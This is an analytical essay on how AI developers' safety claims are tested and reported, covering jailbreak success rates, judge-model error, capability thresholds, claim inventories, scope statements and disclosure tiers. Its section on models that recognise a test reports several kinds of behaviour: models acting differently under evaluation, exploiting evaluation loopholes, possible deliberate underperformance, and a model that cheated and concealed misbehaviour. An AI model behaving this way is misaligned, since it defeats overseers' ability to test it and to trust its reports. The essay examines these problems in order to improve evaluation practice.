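A comparison of attack methods can mislead when one method gets more attempts than the other. One study compared two ways of attacking Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The new method succeeded on 89% of requests and the older one on 31%. But the new method had 392 tries at each request and counted as successful if the best-looking answer was harmful. The older method was judged on a single answer. Even a request with a 1% chance of working each time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore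 does not show that the new method was better.

Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a version of Llama 2. They tried each request up to 50 times, on a setting that makes answers more varied. For 83% of the requests, the judge model scored at least one answer as harmful. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88%, and a single plain attempt reached 31%. The studies used different judge models, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Llama 2 is also an old model, and a current one might resist far better. But with any model whose answers vary, repeating a request gives more chances of getting a harmful answer.

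A developer could report a low or a high rate for the same safeguards, depending on how many attempts it allowed. If it allowed one attempt for the new model and ten for the old one, it could report an improvement that had not happened.

The requests may also be poor examples of harm. The earlier study used prompts meant to break AI companies' rules, including ten on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. On this test, a model would look unsafe if it answered all ten and safe if it refused even the harmless ones.

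The judge can create a false difference between models even when everything else is equal. In one worked example, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. It catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 46%. For the second model, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives a measured rate of 60%. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting its performance separately for each model and attack method.

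A single working attack found through red-teaming is good evidence that a weakness exists, however the testers found it. The problem comes when a developer turns a set of attempts into a percentage and uses it to claim that one model is safer than another.

### Models that recognise a test

Statistical methods that account for chance variation cannot correct for a model that behaves differently because it is being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and that developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research showing that models can give misleading answers in safety tests.

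A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. This problem is most serious for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model will deceive its user or break a rule when it has the chance. Tests of ability are less affected, since recognising that a hard problem is a test does not help the model solve it, but they become unreliable if the model deliberately underperforms.

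*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports, citing an Anthropic document, that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment, meaning how far the model acts as its developers intend. The evaluator considered its own tests unreliable because the model had so often remarked that it was being tested.

When a model remarks that it is being tested, the evaluator at least has a warning. But a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, so a count of such remarks gives only a minimum for how often it recognises tests. A developer that trained a model to stop making these remarks might reduce the count without changing what the model recognises.

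*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures evaluation awareness in frontier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues altered a model's internal activity during a test, which made it behave more as it does in deployment. This method could help show how much awareness affects a test result. However, the developer will release the unaltered model, so the developer would also have to show that the alteration had not changed anything else that mattered.

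METR raised a related concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. It observed that the model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. It also knew, from its own observations and incidents that OpenAI shared, that Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious tendencies.

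Catching clumsy concealment is only modest evidence that a company would catch skilful concealment. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A better test result could then mean either that the model is safer or that its problems are better hidden. METR believes a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot determine which, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* recommends analysing a developer's internal incidents and whether its training may suppress evidence of worse behaviour.

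Evaluators disagree about how much confidence to place in test results. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative about settings that were not tested. But he also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal beyond the task. The two views are compatible, because evidence about current models can be good even while the methods that produced it are becoming less reliable.

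### Thresholds that rest on proxies or vague words

A developer cannot ethically test whether its model would help someone release a pathogen, so it measures a proxy. It may use virology questions to estimate how much practical help the model could give with a weapon, or software tasks to estimate how well the model could automate AI research.

A proxy can help rule out a danger. If a model cannot answer basic questions that anyone making a weapon would need to answer, it is unlikely to help much with the whole project. But a model that answers every question correctly may still be of little use in a laboratory, where physical skill matters. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

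Easy proxies lose their value as models improve. Once a model passes the basic test, the developer needs a harder one or some other argument. Bengio and colleagues note that benchmarks also become saturated, meaning many models score close to the maximum and the test no longer separates them. A developer claiming that its model is below the threshold then has to rely more on expert opinion, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos 5.1.

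A company can also use the proxy itself as the threshold. If it classes a model as dangerous when it scores above 80% on a given test, then "below the threshold" means only that the model scored 80% or less. The claim would be easy to check, but its value would depend on why the company chose that test and that figure.

Vaguely worded thresholds may describe the real danger, but no result clearly meets or fails them. If the threshold is "meaningful help", the developer has to decide, possibly after seeing the results, whether a 1.4-fold increase in success is meaningful. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. Wording also mattered when critics of the GPT-5.3-Codex release accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework.

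Claims about safeguards can be just as vague. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 as launching with "our most robust safeguards to date". To check this, a reader would need to know how OpenAI measured robustness and which earlier safeguards it used for comparison. Even if the claim is true, the company's most robust safeguards may not be robust enough. OpenAI also wrote that it had designed the safeguards to withstand determined misuse, which describes its aim but doesn't show that the safeguards achieve it.

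Setting even a clear threshold means deciding how much risk to accept. Bengio and colleagues found that companies' frameworks differ in how they define thresholds and in what happens when a model reaches one. They also report that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

### What a developer can still say

These problems do not make every safety claim worthless. In most cases a developer can make a narrower statement that its evidence does support.

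| Evidence | Too strong | Defensible |
|---|---|---|
| No failures flagged in 3,000 independent trials, by a judge that catches 60% of failures | "The model does not give harmful answers" | "On requests like these, we are 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.17%" |
| A trial with the results that Hong and colleagues obtained | "The model gives novices no uplift" | "We found no significant uplift, but the data are compatible with a success rate 2.6 times as high" |
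| A low score after four days of expert testing | "The model lacks this ability" | "Experts did not bring out this ability in four days with these tools" |
| Three time horizons from three scoring rules | "The model's time horizon is 11.3 hours" | "The estimate runs from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how we treat cheating" |

A comparison with an earlier model can also be defensible. METR concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a "low-risk incremental improvement" for two dangers: the automation of AI research, and a model copying itself and operating outside human control. It gave a time horizon of between 75 and 350 minutes. It also stated its assumptions, including that OpenAI had made no risk-critical changes to the model's design or training incentives, so a reader can see what would undermine the claim. But the comparison depends on the earlier assessment. If METR had been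 wrong about the previous model, the comparison would carry the error forward. A series of small improvements could also add up to a large one.

Sometimes the most accurate claim a developer can make is that it cannot rule out a danger. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. For similar reasons, Anthropic takes the precaution of treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

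A developer needs much less evidence to say it "cannot rule out" a danger than to say a model is "below the threshold". But the phrase describes only what the testers know, so readers can't tell from it how likely the danger is. One company might use it for a remote possibility and another for something it considers probable. A developer could make the statement more informative by explaining which results worried it and which would have let it rule the danger out.

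A company that cannot rule out a dangerous ability has to show instead that its filters and monitoring will stop people from using it. This is also a claim about absence, so the same 3/n bound applies, and here attackers are trying to cause the failures.

A framework may allow release with extra safeguards at one threshold and demand much costlier measures at the next. A company then has a commercial reason to accept doubt about whether its model has reached the lower threshold, but to claim confidence that it hasn't reached the higher one. The evidence may justify this difference, as it may have for Opus 5.5, when Anthropic assumed the model had reached CB-1 but ruled out CB-2. Readers can judge that only if the company explains why the remaining doubt was enough to trigger the first set of safeguards but not the second.

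## Claim inventories and scope statements

Readers can't check even a narrow safety claim without knowing what the developer tested, under what conditions, and what result would have shown the claim to be false. Chaudhury found that developers often leave some of this out. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS authors to supply this information in a standard form. Each paper would include a claim inventory listing all its safety claims, and each claim would have a scope statement describing the test behind it.

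### The claim inventory

The inventory has five fields for each claim.

| Field | What the authors provide | The risk if they leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Each safety claim in the paper, listed separately | Reviewers miss a claim that appears only in the title or abstract |
| Scope | The system tested and the conditions of the test | Readers apply the result to a different system or setting |
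| Artefacts | The materials someone would need to check the claim, whether or not the authors will release them | Readers cannot tell what evidence is missing |
| Disclosure tier | Whether the evidence is open to everyone, to approved reviewers only, or to no outsider | Readers cannot tell whether anyone independent could examine it |
| Uncertainty | Doubts arising from limited access, changes between checkpoints, changes in deployment, choices about elicitation, and differences between the test and real use | Readers treat an estimate as exact |

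Vishwarupe and colleagues modelled the inventory on the ethics statement that NeurIPS introduced in 2020. They also aligned it with STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

The inventory has no field for the result that would have shown a claim to be false. For a red-team claim, that field would have to include the threshold and the reasons for it. But a threshold such as "medium uplift" doesn't specify how many dangerous answers, on which tests, would have crossed it.

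### The scope statement

The scope statement has four parts, which cover the system, the environment, the pipeline components and the uncertainty.

Authors state which version of the system they tested: a checkpoint from training, one representative of the launch version, one with its refusals relaxed, a stand-in for the deployed product, or the product's actual configuration. If they don't, readers will probably assume they tested the product, which can make a claim look stronger than it is. An early checkpoint may be less capable than the released model, so a low score would understate the risk. If the developer tested the model with its filters on, a low score may reflect the filters, and someone who gets round them may find the dangerous ability intact.

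It is usually easy for a developer to state which version of a model it tested. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran the final rounds of safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released.

The environment can be an offline test, live deployment, or a "protected parallel environment", which presumably means a copy of the live system that ordinary users cannot reach. An offline test might have a model answer a fixed list of questions one at a time, while in use the same model may hold long conversations, search the web and run code. If authors do not say that a refusal rate comes from an offline test, readers may assume it applies to all of these uses.

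The pipeline components are the parts around the model that can affect the result: elicitation, scoring, monitoring, post-processing of answers, and escalation to human staff. If staff review every flagged conversation during a test but only a sample after release, the test result reflects more protection than the product has.

The scoring method can make a similar difference. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says that its standard tests score only the model's final response, while some tests with longer conversations score every response. A model that broke the rules only in the third of ten responses would pass the standard test but get 90% if every response were scored. A reader who saw only the two scores could not tell that they described the same conversation.

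The uncertainty part covers the judge model's error rate, evaluation awareness, and differences between the test and real use. Without it, a figure looks more precise than it is. But authors can complete this part by admitting they measured none of these, which is honest but doesn't tell readers how large the error might be.

Vishwarupe and colleagues would treat a claim as "scope-limited" if its scope statement is inadequate, whatever its disclosure tier. They use the same term for any claim about deployment that rests on offline tests, even if the authors describe those tests fully. Separate terms would be clearer because readers could then tell a careful author from one who left the information out.

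The four parts also omit which dangers the evaluators tested for and what kind of attacker they had in mind. The Future of Life Institute reports that the evaluations of Sonnet 4.5 concentrated on biological risks and did not test for chemical ones. A developer could complete all four parts accurately for tests like these and still present the result as covering both biological and chemical risks.

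### The five checklist questions

NeurIPS authors already complete a checklist when they submit a paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues would add five questions, here slightly reworded:

1. Does the paper make a frontier AI safety claim?
2. Which disclosure tier applies to each claim, and why?
3. Have the authors provided the prompts, judge specifications, scoring rules and version identifiers under that tier?
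4. What is the scope of each claim, including the type of checkpoint, the test environment and the pipeline components?
5. Do the authors report confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty for every numerical safety claim?

Authors who answer "no" to the first question can skip the rest. A reviewer who finds a safety claim in such a paper alerts the area chair, who oversees a group of submissions. Missing or vague scope statements lead to a request for revision, as do figures without a measure of uncertainty. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that the first question would take minutes and a full inventory several hours.

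In the first year, ordinary reviewers would check only that the inventory and scope statements were present and coherent, and would refer a claim to specialists if judging its validity required expert knowledge. A paper could therefore pass this check even if one of its claims was false.

The questions also leave a small gap, because an author could answer the fourth and fifth properly without mentioning evaluation awareness. The fourth covers three parts of the scope statement, and the fifth covers uncertainty only for numbers, but evaluation awareness is often hard to express as a number.

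### An invented submission

The submission that Vishwarupe and colleagues invented is about a fictional model called Frontier-7B. Its title is "Constitutional Refusal Training Reduces CBRN Uplift on Frontier-7B Below Critical Capability Threshold". Constitutional training teaches a model to follow a written set of principles, in this case so that it refuses dangerous requests. The inventory contains three claims:

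- **C1, controlled tier.** With constitutional training, the model does not exceed "CCL-3", or medium uplift, on 2,400 internal CBRN prompts scored by a panel of judges.
- **C2, public tier.** On a public set of CBRN prompts, the training changes the refusal rate from 71% to 94%, a difference of 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.4 to 26.7).
- **C3, restricted tier.** Ninety days of monitoring suggest no escalation in incidents. The fictional authors offer this as context and not as a reason for release.

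In the original wording of C2, the training "reduces" the refusal rate, but a change from 71% to 94% is an increase. The verb is probably the mistake, since the training is meant to make the model refuse more. Anyone who repeated the sentence without its numbers would report the opposite of the result.

According to the scope statement for C1, the authors tested launch candidate v3.2.1 offline, with refusals relaxed and all safeguards off. They gave the model no worked examples and no agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task in steps). They did not estimate the judge model's error rate, measure the difference between the test and deployment, or control for evaluation awareness.

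A confidential panel of reviewers finds C1 adequately supported within this scope, with three caveats:

- The judge model disagreed with the majority of human raters on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the authors did not allow for this when they compared the result with the threshold.
- The authors tested the model without agent scaffolding, so the claim covers only uses in which the model does not act as an agent.
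- Nobody tested how evaluation awareness affected the result.

### Whether the evidence supports the title

According to the title, refusal training brought the model below the threshold. C1 cannot show this, because the authors relaxed the model's refusals before testing it. If that undid the training, the model was below the threshold without it. The training may instead have reduced the model's ability in a way that persisted after the refusals were relaxed. Showing that would require testing a version that never had the training, which C1 does not include.

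C2 does compare the model before and after training, but it measures how often the model refuses and not how much help it gives.

C1 is better evidence about ability. If a model gives little help even with its safeguards off, an attacker would gain little by bypassing them. But relaxing refusals can also lower a score by damaging the model. McCaslin and colleagues cite two chemical and biological tests by OpenAI in which the version with safeguards outscored the one without, and they recommend testing both versions.

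An experiment could test the title's claim by giving the model the same prompts before and after constitutional training, leaving its refusals on and including jailbreak attempts. The claim would hold if the model exceeded CCL-3 before that training but not after it.

None of the panel's three caveats covers this problem. The panel may have been right to approve C1 as worded, because the inventory omits the title's causal claim, which should have been a fourth entry. A reviewer could have caught the omission by checking the inventory against the title, without seeing any confidential evidence.

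Accounts of the judge model also conflict. The paper states that the model's error rate was not estimated, yet the panel gives a disagreement rate of about 8% and treats it as already acknowledged in the paper. Reviewers therefore need to check the scope statement against the evidence as carefully as they check the claim.

### A scoped version of the claim

The authors could replace the title's claim with something like this:

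> Launch candidate v3.2.1 of Frontier-7B, tested with its refusals relaxed and safeguards off, stayed below our threshold for medium uplift on 2,400 CBRN prompts. We set the threshold in advance at 24 answers giving medium uplift. We ran the test offline, without worked examples or agent scaffolding, and did not control for evaluation awareness. Our judge model's ratings differed from those of most human raters on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample. We did not test how much refusal training contributed.

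The figure of 24 is only an example, because the public part of the submission gives no figure. If the claim included one, a reviewer with the transcripts could count the dangerous answers and find the claim false.

It would also show how much the judge's errors matter. At a disagreement rate of 8%, the judge and the human majority would differ on about 190 of the 2,400 answers. If the threshold were 24 dangerous answers, or 1% of the total, that many disagreements could easily hide a result above it. The submission's public summary describes the panel's three caveats as minor, which might be true for a threshold of 1,000 dangerous answers but not for one of 24.

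### STREAM and Audit Cards

STREAM fills some of the gaps in the inventory. McCaslin and colleagues settled on its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria fall into six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, performance, human or other baselines, and interpretation.

Several STREAM criteria overlap with the scope statement. Developers identify the version they tested, the active safeguards and the elicitation methods. If they did not test the released version, they can get full credit only by estimating how its abilities differ from those of the tested version. STREAM also requires a description of the threat, including the type of attacker, the route to misuse and the abilities that would make it possible.

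Another criterion covers whether a claim can fail. Developers state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and, for full credit, whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In a fictional example, a developer tells government institutes before testing that it will move a model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold. The conditions include the model scoring above the average human expert on two or more tests, the model raising novices' success by at least 30 percentage points, and red-teamers getting past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. A developer could still choose lenient conditions, but readers could see that it had done so.

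*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM, which all three authors helped to write, to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria it counts, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were only partly met. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what would have falsified the conclusions.

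Individual tests met fewer of the criteria than these combined figures suggest. Claude Opus 4's best-documented test met 11 of 23 criteria at least in part, o3's met 11 of 20, and Gemini's met 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues also show how missing context can make a result look more reassuring. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer. When the test's designers asked for every correct answer, a harder task, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden a real gain, though OpenAI could not have cited the designers' recommended method because they published it only after OpenAI's report.

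Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One comparison was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

Reed and colleagues chose the three reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so the counts probably make the industry's reporting in spring 2025 look better than it was. The reports also came out before STREAM, so the counts may not describe current reports. Scoring involved judgment, although the team sent its assessments to the companies for comment.

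*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader template, for any formal evaluation of an AI model, whether it uses a benchmark, red-teaming or an uplift study. Auditors justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. They also report who they are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. Vishwarupe and colleagues ask authors for much less information about the evaluators, though a developer's choice of paid evaluator could affect the result as much as its choice of prompts.

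Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on each of the nine elements, with 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The average score was 0.86. Eighteen of the 20 reports acknowledged limitations, but only seven specified the auditors' access and resources, and only three gave details of how the developer chose the auditors or of the auditors' contracts or conflicts of interest.

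Both standards assess reporting rather than test quality. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could meet every STREAM criterion while describing a poor evaluation. STREAM also covers only benchmarks, so it would not be enough for the expert red-teaming and uplift studies behind many claims about weapons.

### Conditions that no test reproduces

One objection to the whole approach is that tests are repeatable only under fixed conditions, while people use models in changing conditions. Users send requests the test did not include, attackers adapt, and developers connect models to new tools.

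Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that a scope statement lets developers trace the difference between the test and real use, which they must be able to do before they can reduce it. This is a reasonable defence, but it concedes that a scope statement does not show how large the difference is. Two claims with identical scope statements could be wrong by very different amounts, so a reader who learns that a developer tested the model offline may still not know how much worse it would perform in use.

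Developers can narrow the gap by testing under more realistic conditions. OpenAI piloted a check of GPT-5.4 Thinking on prompts that resembled real user traffic, with identifying details removed. Such a check can reveal common failures that an artificial test misses, but it is less useful for rare attacks and for uses that people have not yet invented.

In the invented submission, C3 is supported by 90 days of monitoring during actual use. It carries the least weight of the three claims because no outsider can examine that evidence. This rule is sensible, since readers would otherwise have to take the developer's word, but a scheme built around disclosure can then give the least weight to the most realistic evidence. The rule would also give developers a reason to make monitoring data available for controlled review.

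### How caveats disappear

A careful scope statement does little good if people repeat the claim without it. In the invented submission, the panel describes its three caveats in full, but the public summary mentions only "three minor adequacy gaps" and refers readers to an appendix. Even if everyone involved is acting in good faith, a journalist might then write that independent reviewers had confirmed the model was below the threshold.

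Caveats can also get lost in real reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods. Some of the ten AI evaluation experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that policymakers lack the time and technical background to read the reports closely. Policymakers may therefore be especially likely to miss a claim's limits, even though they are the people most likely to act on it.

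Evaluators can partly protect their findings by publishing them separately, though this works only for readers who look beyond the company's account. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio releases its own report or statement alongside the company's so that its findings aren't taken out of context. It also publishes corrections if it finds an error or changes its opinion.

A more direct remedy is to put the most important limit in the same sentence as the claim. "Below our threshold in offline tests without agent scaffolding" is harder to misquote than "below our threshold" with a note 80 pages later. Authors cannot fit every caveat into a sentence, so they should choose the ones that would change a reader's decision. For C1, the lack of agent scaffolding in the tests would matter more than the exact version number to a company planning to use the model as an agent, although a reviewer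 would need the version number.

### When a claim lapses

A scope statement ties a claim to a particular checkpoint, but developers often update a model without changing its name. The claim inventory would require authors to mention uncertainty from changes between checkpoints, but not to state when the claim stops applying.

Audit Cards include "obsolescence criteria", which state what events could make a finding out of date. Staufer and colleagues give as examples substantial further training, changes in system components and changes in how people use the model. None of the 20 reports they examined stated any such criteria.

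A claim about a past test, such as "Version 3.2.1 refused 94% of these prompts", remains true whatever happens to later versions. A claim such as "Frontier-7B is below the threshold" can become false when the model is updated, because readers will apply it to whichever version is on sale. It can also become false without any change to the model, if someone discovers a better way to elicit its abilities. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to predict how much a model's performance could improve over the next three to six months as elicitation methods and tools get better. For models with public weights, they extend the period to 12 to 24 months, since the developer cannot withdraw the weights.

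Comparisons between models can also go out of date. When OpenAI published new safety results for GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, it warned that readers should generally not compare them directly with scores in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. It retested an earlier production model to provide a fairer comparison. A claim that one model is safer than another should therefore identify the versions of both the test and the models.

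Deciding which updates need a new evaluation is harder. Google's safety framework commits the company to evaluations when an update includes "meaningful new capabilities". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* compares this promise with the release of an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 on February 12, 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The gap is large enough that a reader would want to know whether the earlier safety findings still held. However, it does not isolate the effect of the update, because Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro are different products, and a higher reasoning score does not prove that a model has become more dangerous. The word "meaningful" leaves Google to decide whether an update like this one requires a new evaluation.

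A stricter rule would make every claim lapse when the checkpoint changes, unless the developer explained why it still applied. For a minor update, the developer might repeat a small set of tests and show that the scores had barely changed. For a large one, it would have to repeat the main evaluations. This would put the burden on the developer, which knows what it changed, but it would also add time to every release. To catch small changes that build up, the developer should compare each new checkpoint with the last one it evaluated fully, not just with the previous one.

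## Three tiers of disclosure

A claim inventory lists the evidence behind each safety claim and states who may see it. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that the less of this evidence outsiders can examine, the less those making the claim may conclude from it.

### What each tier requires

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors supply | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publishing the artefacts would not materially raise misuse, security, privacy or legal risks | Prompts, code, scoring rules, datasets or substitutes for them, version identifiers, and instructions good enough for someone else to rerun the test | The same conclusions as any other empirical result |
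| Controlled | Publication would create a material risk, but approved outsiders can examine the artefacts in confidence | Private access for the reviewers. For everyone else, a summary of methods and results, the reasons for redactions, and the reviewers' statement of scope | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim, the reasons for the restriction, and why neither of the other tiers is possible | Context or description only |

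The public tier is the default, and authors who want a different tier must justify it in writing. A paper whose main empirical result depends on restricted evidence would not be suitable for NeurIPS as an empirical safety paper.

Vishwarupe and colleagues do not list commercial secrecy as a reason to move evidence out of the public tier, yet they give "proprietary but non-hazardous" test pipelines as an example of controlled material that a single reviewer could handle. Developers often cite trade secrets when they withhold evidence, and a conference would have to decide whether that reason is valid before using the scheme. If it is, a developer could keep almost any internal test out of public view; otherwise, a developer with a harmless but valuable test would have to publish it or weaken the claim it supports.

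### Routing a claim

Authors would choose a tier as follows:

1. Decide whether the paper makes a frontier safety claim. If it does not, the remaining steps do not apply.
2. For each claim, ask whether publishing the artefacts would raise the risk of misuse. If it would not, the claim belongs in the public tier.
3. If it would, ask whether a qualified confidential panel could review the artefacts. If so, the claim belongs in the controlled tier.
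4. If no panel could review them, place the claim in the restricted tier and weaken it to match.

Reviewers then check the choice. Three examples show how the steps work.

If a developer reports that its model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, the claim goes in the public tier. The prompts are already public, so the developer only has to add its scoring rules, its judge model's instructions, the model version and directions for rerunning the test. Readers can then check the 94% figure, but not whether it is high enough.

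A developer reports that outside experts red-teamed its model and found no uplift above its threshold for biological weapons. Publishing the experts' prompts and the model's answers could help an attacker, but a panel could read them in confidence, so the claim goes in the controlled tier. If the panel finds the evidence adequate, the authors may write "below our threshold", together with the scope and the panel's caveats. However, the panel would mostly inspect records rather than repeat the experts' work.

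A developer has built an automated system that takes a model through the steps of making a weapon and checks its work. The company considers the system too dangerous to show to anyone else. A claim based on this test goes in the restricted tier, and the authors could write: "We also ran an internal test that we cannot share. Our conclusions do not depend on it."

### Right-scaling

Vishwarupe and colleagues use "right-scaling" to mean weakening a conclusion until the evidence that others can examine supports it. A restricted claim can stay in the paper as context, operational experience or a note that restricted evidence exists. It cannot be the basis for saying that a model is below a threshold, that its safeguards are adequate or that the test results support its release.

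Secrecy gives readers less reason to trust a reported test result, even though it does not make the test less accurate. Suppose a sound test would correctly place 95% of safe models below the threshold and wrongly place 10% of dangerous models there. Readers who initially thought a model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous should be about 90% confident that it is safe after a "below" result.

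Now suppose those readers cannot examine the test. They think there is a 30% chance that error or selective reporting would have produced a reassuring result whatever the truth. The probability of a "below" result is then:

- for a safe model, 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 = 96.5%
- for a dangerous model, 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 = 37%

Their confidence should be 0.965 / (0.965 + 0.37), or about 72%.

These invented figures show both the case for right-scaling and its drawback. The hidden test should persuade readers much less than an open one, but it should still raise their confidence from 50% to 72%. Under right-scaling, the test carries no weight in support of a threshold claim. The main defence of such a strict rule is practical, since readers have no good way to estimate the 30%, but a conference reviewer can easily check whether a conclusion relies on restricted evidence.

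The rule works less well for bad news. Vishwarupe and colleagues write that restricted evidence is "not sufficient for threshold-crossing" claims, which could include a developer's warning that its model *has* crossed a threshold. Readers have less reason to suspect such a warning, because companies rarely gain by announcing that their product is dangerous. The rule should probably apply only to reassuring claims. Otherwise, a developer that found a serious danger in a secret test could mention it only as background.

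### The most dangerous tests

The rule is hardest to defend for the tests that matter most. Vishwarupe and colleagues give "live CBRN uplift harnesses", which are working systems for measuring how much a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as an example of material too sensitive even for confidential review. A developer with such a system might have the best evidence about its model and still be unable to cite it for a threshold claim. A competitor that had used only weaker written questions could show them to a panel and keep a much stronger conclusion.

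This could push developers towards tests that are easy to share. To avoid this, they could run a shareable test to support the published claim and a restricted one as an internal check. That works only if the shareable test is strong enough to support the claim by itself.

Cleared government reviewers would help more. Under the routing steps, a claim is restricted only if no qualified panel can review it, so having a reviewer with the right clearance and facilities would move it into the controlled tier. The proposal would already send claims about weapons uplift to a national AI safety institute equipped for chemical and biological work, and its example submission, which is invented, puts a CBRN test in the controlled tier. If such institutes take part, the live CBRN system is a poor example of evidence that nobody can review.

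The restricted tier would then shrink, probably by a lot, but some cases would remain:

- The law may forbid the developer to send the material to the country where the reviewer works.
- A government may classify the verdict as well as the evidence, which would leave the reviewers unable to publish anything useful.
- The only cleared reviewers may have designed the test themselves, in which case they would be checking their own work.

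Lack of capacity is a different problem, because the proposed pilot would take at most five papers per conference cycle. An author whose paper missed out could say that review was not feasible, and the proposal has no plan for excess demand before the third year. At present, authors would have to explain why confidential review was impossible, but not show that they had tried to arrange it. To stop them from using the restricted tier too freely, a conference could ask which reviewers they had approached and why each had been unable to help.

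### How authors could misuse the tiers

Authors could abuse the tiers by calling harmless material sensitive to avoid publishing it. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose two checks. At submission, ordinary reviewers would compare the requested tier with the wording of the claim and flag any restricted claim that the authors had not explicitly weakened. From the second year, the confidential panel would also examine whether controlled artefacts needed protection, and could move the claim to the public tier if they did not.

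In the first year there would be no review panel. Ordinary reviewers would have to judge, without seeing the material, whether it was too sensitive to publish, so a developer with a well-written excuse would probably be allowed to withhold it. The "controlled" label would also mean little that year, since authors could declare that tier before the conference had anyone to carry out the review.

Authors could misuse the tiers in other ways that these checks may miss:

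- **Publishing too much.** The public tier supports the strongest conclusions, so authors have a reason to release material that they should have protected. Neither check is aimed at this, and a reviewer who notices the problem may be too late if the authors have already posted the paper online.
- **Bundling.** The tier applies to a whole claim, but a claim may rest on both dangerous prompts and a harmless scoring guide. Authors could keep both confidential by citing the prompts. Choosing a tier for each artefact would prevent this, at the cost of more paperwork.
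- **Selecting.** Authors could publish a favourable test and restrict an unfavourable one. A reader would see that a restricted test existed, but not that it pointed the other way.
- **Hinting.** "Nothing in our restricted tests changed our release plans" is worded as context, but most readers would take it as a reason to think the model safe. Reviewers should treat it as one.

Authors would not make the final decision on the tier, but nobody could force them to publish. If they refused to move a claim to the public tier, the senior programme committee, which oversees reviewing, would lower the claim's stated strength in its summary of the reviews, and the paper would carry a label to that effect. Authors could appeal, and the panel would hear their rebuttal at one further meeting. Authors who had requested controlled review in bad faith would face harsher penalties.

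### Disclosure labels

From the third year, accepted papers would carry one of three labels: "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim". The labels are based on a badge scheme run by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes computing research. ACM's badges distinguish between available artefacts, reviewed artefacts and validated results. Authors may show proprietary artefacts to ACM's reviewers without publishing them.

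The proposed labels would lose some of that detail. "Publicly Reproducible" would mean that the authors had released enough material for someone to repeat the test, even if nobody had tried and the result might not hold up. ACM avoids this confusion by treating availability and validation separately.

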